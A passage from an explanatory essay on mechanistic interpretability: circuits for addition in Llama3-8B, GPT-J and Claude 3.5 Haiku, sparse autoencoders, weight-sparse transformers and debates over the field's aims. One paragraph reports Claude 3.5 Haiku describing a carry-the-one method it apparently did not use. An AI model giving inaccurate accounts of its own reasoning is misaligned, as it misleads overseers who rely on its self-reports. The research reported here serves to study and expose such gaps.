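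About 200 hidden units in each of the middle and later layers were enough for most of Llama3-8B's performance on each operation. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these units to at least one rule. They counted a unit as a match if the prompts that activated it overlapped by more than 60% with those the rule predicted, and they had chosen the types of rule themselves, so the 91% figure alone is weak evidence. The ablations are stronger evidence, because silencing the units for one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points on prompts that fit the rule, and by less on others. In Pythia, silencing 25 units per layer that matched a prompt's rules brought accuracy close to zero.

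The rules also help explain Llama3-8B's mistakes. The prompts it got wrong matched more rules on average than those it got right, but the matching units gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

Some of this disagreement may be about how to describe the same hidden units. A unit that is active whenever the first number is even follows a wave with T = 2, and one that responds to the last digit follows waves with T = 10 and shorter. But Kantamneni and Tegmark think the model works out the position of the sum before it reads off the answer, while Nikankin and colleagues describe a collection of rules in no particular order. To decide between these accounts, researchers could change the position of the sum in the middle layers and check whether every later rule then follows the new sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark's swaps at the end of the prompt are a partial test of this, and the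 results support the helix. But when they replaced the most important hidden units in GPT-J with their formulas, the model kept only about 75% of the performance it had with the units' real values, so other mechanisms may also be involved.

### Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum. On this path, a feature (an internal pattern that the researchers could label) for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 leads to a feature for sums near 92. The other path handles the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, the paths give 95.

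The last-digit feature works like an entry in a memorized addition table, and it is also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In one example, the model had to predict the year of a journal article from the volume number. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 was 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

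When asked how it had added the numbers, Claude described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues saw no sign that it had used this method. They think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add separately.

| Networks | How they represent a number | How they combine two numbers |
|---|---|---|
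| Small networks for modular addition | A position on each of several circles | Disputed: by a full rotation, or from a midpoint |
| Mid-sized language models, according to the helix account | Circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and a line | Perhaps by multiplying waves |
| Mid-sized language models, according to the rules account | Patterns such as "even" or "in a certain range" | Each matching rule adds support for certain answers |
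| Claude 3.5 Haiku | The last digit and the approximate size | Lookup features for pairs of digits and pairs of approximate sizes |

The closest match is between the small networks and the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the Clock because researchers had found it in a small network, and a predicted match is better evidence than one noticed afterwards. But the five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network have no obvious connection to how people write numbers, whereas the helix's periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 suit the decimal system. A language model also has to represent a number's size, because ordinary sums don't wrap around.

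Haiku's last-digit path wraps around after 10, as in modular addition, but its lookup features look quite unlike a rotation. Its parallel paths are more like those in a different small network. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) found that a one-layer transformer trained on longer numbers handles each digit in a separate stream and uses different algorithms for different positions. The resemblance is loose, since Haiku's paths differ in precision rather than in which digit they produce. The lookup features may also partly result from how Lindsey and colleagues describe the model, using features that are mostly inactive. A smooth wave described this way could look like a set of separate table entries.

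### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

For a method developed on small networks to be useful on large ones, the obstacle it removes must exist in both, but the networks don't need to share mechanisms. One such obstacle is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has hidden units. Anthropic studied it in networks with 2 to 40 hidden units, according to an essay in The Transmitter.

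Suppose a network with two hidden units must track whether a text mentions cats, taxes or Peru. It can give each topic a direction in the plane of the two units, 120 degrees apart. To read off a topic, a later unit multiplies the hidden values by the coordinates of that topic's direction and adds the products. If the text mentions only cats, the result is 1 for cats and −0.5 for each of the other topics, and ReLU turns the negative values into 0. If the text mentions both cats and taxes, each comes out as only 0.5, so the arrangement works best for features that rarely occur together. Neither hidden unit stands for a single topic.

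A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to undo superposition. In its standard form, it turns a model's hidden values into a much longer list of features, often millions, and then tries to reconstruct the hidden values from them:

features = ReLU(encoder weights × hidden values + biases)
reconstruction = decoder weights × features + biases
loss = squared error of the reconstruction + λ × sum of the features

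The last term penalizes active features, so only a few are active at a time. Increasing λ reduces the number of active features and makes the reconstruction worse.

Researchers choose the features in a toy network, so they can check whether the autoencoder finds them. They have no such list for a language model, but they can read the texts that activate a feature and see whether those texts have something in common. That tests whether the feature has a meaning, but not whether the model uses it in its computation.

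Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda wrote that computations are hard to trace through these features because each feature usually combines an enormous number of hidden units, each with its own activation function. The resulting circuits are either too large to work with or don't separate what the model does on one input from what it does in general. To avoid this, they used transcoders, which learn to imitate a whole layer with only a few features active at a time.

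Anthropic developed this idea further in *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey and colleagues used it to study Haiku. Their stand-in for the model has 30 million features but doesn't reproduce the model exactly, so they add error terms that nobody can interpret. They also take the model's attention patterns as given instead of explaining them. They test their findings by changing features in the real model. They estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and note that even for those it captured only a small part of the mechanism.

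The idea from toy networks gave researchers a plausible reason why single hidden units are hard to interpret, and a way to find features that are easier to interpret. But researchers could not tell from the toy networks how much of a commercial model those features would fail to describe.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Researchers can also try to prevent the tangle instead of undoing it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table and set the others to zero, gradually lowering the number they kept. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each hidden unit has few connections as a result, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many units.

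Researchers tested the sparse models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze the rest of the network at its average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same training loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

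In one task, the model must close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit that does this has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One hidden unit detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first unit's output to find the opening mark, then copies the second's output to the end of the text, where that output determines which closing mark the model produces.

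Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. The researchers saw that this method should fail on long lists. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 that a single bracket gives among 10 tokens. The sparse model did fail on long nested lists, which is good evidence for the explanation of how it works. Dense models of similar ability also failed, which suggests that they use a similar method, although different methods can fail on the same inputs.

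Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, both to train and to run. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the models easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers struggled to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the computation remain unexplained even in the small models.

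Gao and colleagues tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between the hidden values of the two models. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened the text and translated that change for the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary, and the dense model had only four layers.

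*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers are individually interpretable. The same is not true of dense models, including Pythia-70m, which the study used for comparison. Researchers would need to find another way of describing the weights of ordinary models, in which single numbers have a meaning, before using this method on them.

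### Whether failure carries over

The Alignment Research Center thinks that researchers have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex networks, compared with partly understanding extremely complex ones. GPT-J has about 14 million times as many parameters as the 432-parameter network that the center has not fully explained. The center calls fully understanding its small networks "practically a prerequisite" for ambitious work on language models. Its argument can be put like this:

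1. Language models can easily do the tasks that the small networks do.
2. A full understanding of a language model would include how it does these tasks.
3. If researchers could explain how a language model does a task, they could also explain a small network that does only that task.
4. Researchers can't yet explain some of the small networks.
5. Therefore, they are not yet able to fully understand a language model.

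The third premise is the most doubtful. A network with 16 hidden units must store all the information it needs about ten numbers in 16 values, while a large model may have room to store different facts separately. The center's own hand-set network for the same task gives this objection some support, since it has more hidden units than the trained one and is easier to understand. Similarly, when Gao and colleagues trained larger sparse models with the same number of nonzero weights, the models were both more capable and easier to interpret.

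But extra room alone doesn't seem to make a network easy to understand. Haiku is far larger than any of these networks, and Lindsey and colleagues still needed a separate stand-in with millions of features to make sense of it. Large models also do many tasks with the same weights, which gives features more chances to interfere with one another. A direct test would be to find the part of a language model that picks the second-largest of ten numbers and see whether its accuracy is easier to estimate than that of the 432-parameter network.

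The essay in The Transmitter makes a related argument about particular methods. If a method fails on toy networks, it is hard to see why the problem would disappear in larger ones. This is convincing when researchers know why the method failed and the reason also applies to large models. For example, silencing one unit at a time can mislead when two units can do the same job, which is no less likely in a large network. The argument is weaker when the subject of study hardly exists in small networks. The essay's example is deep vision networks, whose layers respond first to edges, then to shapes and then to objects.

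One can accept the argument and still doubt that anyone needs full understanding. People who want to make AI systems safer may only need to understand certain behaviours. Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model just on situations involving deception or refusal, which would take much less computation than explaining a whole model. Lindsey and colleagues did not have to explain all of Haiku to show that its account of how it added numbers was wrong.

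Whether partial understanding is enough depends on the purpose. It can reveal a problem, as it did with the bracket circuit, but it can't easily show that there are no others. For instance, Keane's account of the 432-parameter network left out the interference that causes the network's errors. A rare dangerous behaviour may well lie in the part of a model that nobody has explained.

AI systems may also do the interpreting. Gao and colleagues spent about a researcher's working day on each of three circuits, and they think the circuits behind complex behaviour in more capable models may be too large for people to study without automation. If AI systems can do this work, what people have managed so far is weaker evidence of what is possible. Small networks would still be relevant, because anyone can measure their accuracy and use it to check an automated explanation. Gao and colleagues also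 suspect that automated interpretation is limited mainly by a lack of good units for describing a computation. If so, more capable interpreters would still need better units, or would have to invent them.

### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

In late 2025, these questions became part of a public debate about the field's aims. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind argued for a pragmatic approach, having turned from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on concrete safety problems where researchers can measure whether their methods help. On this view, failing to explain a 432-parameter network matters only if it makes such problems harder to solve.

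Leo Gao, the first author of the work on weight-sparse transformers, defended the aim of understanding networks completely. One reason OpenAI gives for this aim in its account of the work is that an explanation that starts from the smallest parts of a network relies on fewer assumptions. Researchers can already monitor some models by reading the reasoning they write out before they answer, but OpenAI says this may stop working as models change. It calls its own project "a very ambitious bet" and grants that explanations built from the smallest parts have been less useful so far and that the path to explaining complex behaviour this way is much longer.

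The two sides could agree about most of the evidence in this section. Lindsey and colleagues' results on Haiku succeed in showing something useful about a commercial model, but they are only a beginning if the goal is to account for everything it does. The Alignment Research Center has ambitious theoretical aims, but it points out that partial success at estimating the probability of rare failures could have practical benefits.

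Others doubt that the ambitious aim is achievable. In May 2025, for example, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott published a commentary in AI Frontiers titled *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability*. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, as Lillicrap and Kording had suggested for networks that play Go. The small cases can't settle this, because people chose most of their tasks for having short rules. Even for addition, which has a short rule, two groups who studied the same language models still disagree about whether the models follow one.
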